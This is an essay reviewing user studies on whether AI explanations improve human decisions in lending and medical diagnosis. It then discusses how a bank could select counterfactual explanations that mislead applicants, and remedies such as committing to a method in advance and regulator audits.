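*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment in which 288 people recruited online accepted or rejected loan requests. Each person practised on eight requests and then decided eight more, with a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI. A second saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: three similar cases, SHAP values, an Anchors rule or three counterfactuals from DiCE.

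SHAP did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions, although the researchers had expected it to give the most accurate ones. No other type of explanation produced a significant improvement at the strict threshold they had set. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts.

The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence made the odds that a participant would agree with the AI about 3.4 times as large. But the researchers had chosen the eight requests so that only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. A bank worried about how much its officers rely on the score should probably check its confidence figures before redesigning its explanations.

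A follow-up analysis was more favorable to counterfactuals. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right, but their accuracy figures suggest that the main benefit was helping people resist bad advice. This reading assumes that wrong advice is the reference case, as their wording implies. Counterfactuals would then have raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. The result is exploratory, and the study's baseline was the group without AI, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

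The participants acted as lenders, and most had little or no lending experience. The study therefore gives some idea of how a new loan officer might react to an explanation, but it doesn't show whether a refused applicant could use one.

### Diagnosing with explanations

Medical studies have the advantage of professional participants. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each doctor saw 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named the visual signs that dermatologists look for and marked where they were.

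Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles classified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations, or about three times Haag's average. However, 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The doctors saw the same images in both phases and always got the explanations in the second, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the images again.

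In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by giving each doctor at most one kind of support. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a plain diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

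The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group with the plain diagnosis. But the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against 75% for the plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. In a regression that adjusted for the AI's correctness, the reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy. The radiologists' improvement may therefore have come from seeing the reasoning, or mostly from the AI being right more often.

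Other medical evidence is just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect, and two a decline. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians made dosing decisions for 40 patients without AI, with AI advice alone, and with AI advice plus an explanation. The improvement was slight and not significant, but eight clinicians are too few to support a firm conclusion.

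### Reliance on wrong advice

The average can hide two opposite effects, because an explanation may help one doctor notice that the AI is wrong and persuade another that it is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) emphasises the second effect. It cites an experiment in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" and didn't judge each one by its content. The presence of an explanation made them rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong.

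When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the AI in about 31% of cases with the plain diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. With the ranked list, they adopted the AI's wrong first choice 80% of the time. Doctors are used to such lists, which may be why this one looked trustworthy. The AI made its mistakes on different cases in each format, though, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable.

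However, some evidence suggests that explanations can help people respond better to incorrect AI advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI were wrong, some switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong one. The medical review also found studies in which explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

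Part of the difference may come from whether people can check the explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found that explanations rarely enable a person working with an AI to do better than either would alone. It argues that explanations help when they let the person verify the AI's advice. If an explanation marks part of a mole and names a sign found there, a dermatologist can look to see whether the sign is present. A loan officer who reads that debt contributed 0.12 to a score can confirm the amount of the debt but has nothing to compare the 0.12 with. A list of similar past customers with their repayment records would give the officer something to check.

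*Beyond Explainable AI* proposes making people think before they accept advice, for example by asking them why the recommendation might be wrong. A bank could have its officers record their own judgement before they see the score. This would take more time, and officers might treat it as a formality, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation.

These studies are mostly about people who make decisions with AI. A refused loan applicant has other aims, such as correcting an error, contesting the refusal or getting approved next time. A bank could directly measure whether a card helps applicants achieve these aims by sending a counterfactual with a card to a random half of those it refuses and the counterfactual alone to the rest. After a year, it could compare how many in each group had found a mistake in their data and how many had followed the advice and got the loan.

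### When the provider picks the explanation

The bank chooses the explanation, and its interests may conflict with the applicant's. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post hoc methods can't be relied on when the provider's and recipient's interests conflict. A complex model's output usually has no single correct explanation. Different methods give different explanations, and each method has settings that someone must choose. The bank can therefore keep an accurate model and still find an explanation that the applicant can't contest, without tampering with the method.

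Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant but would have approved her if she had owed 5,000 euros less, or if she had lived two streets away. The bank sends her only the counterfactual about debt. If she complains, an auditor can run the model with the smaller debt, see it approve the loan and conclude that the letter was accurate. Nothing in the letter would lead her or the auditor to ask about the address.

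The bank might do this to avoid liability, promote its own beliefs or make more money, according to *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023). Avoiding liability includes "fairwashing", or creating a false impression that a model is fair. The bank might also advise customers to open a savings account with it when paying off a rival's loan would work just as well. The choice needn't be deliberate. A team that tries three methods and keeps the one whose results look most sensible may discard the explanations that would have exposed a fault.

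*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warned that an explainer could choose explanations that discourage people from questioning a decision, particularly when the purpose is to build trust. It proposes making explanation a dialogue in which the recipient can ask about alternatives and argue about whether the decision was justified. The applicant could then ask whether a different address would have changed the result, but this works only if she thinks to ask and the bank has to answer.

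Another remedy is to disclose how the system chose the explanation. *Clash of the Explainers* (2023) describes software that weighs arguments for and against each method in a given context and can show the recipient every step of the reasoning. That would expose an arbitrary choice, although a bank could still write selection rules that served its own interests. The paper also proposes that the software fall back on a default explanation when no method fits, on the view that some explanation is better than none. That view is doubtful if merely receiving an explanation makes people more trusting.

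Explanation Cards would give an auditor more to test, because their claims cover a whole region. If the claim is that anyone with more than 100 marks in savings who meets the other conditions will be approved, the auditor can disprove it by finding one such applicant whom the model refuses. But the bank still decides which counterfactual gets a card.

The bank would find it harder to pick favourable explanations if it had to commit to its method, settings and rule for choosing among counterfactuals before it saw any results, and use them for every applicant. Under one possible rule, it would report the two or three smallest changes of different kinds, including changes to features the applicant can't control, so she would learn about the address as well as the debt.

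Even then, a regulator shouldn't rely on the letters to find out whether a model discriminates. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them showing that local explanations are hard to audit after the fact. A regulator with access to the model can instead change the address in a few thousand applications and count how many decisions change.
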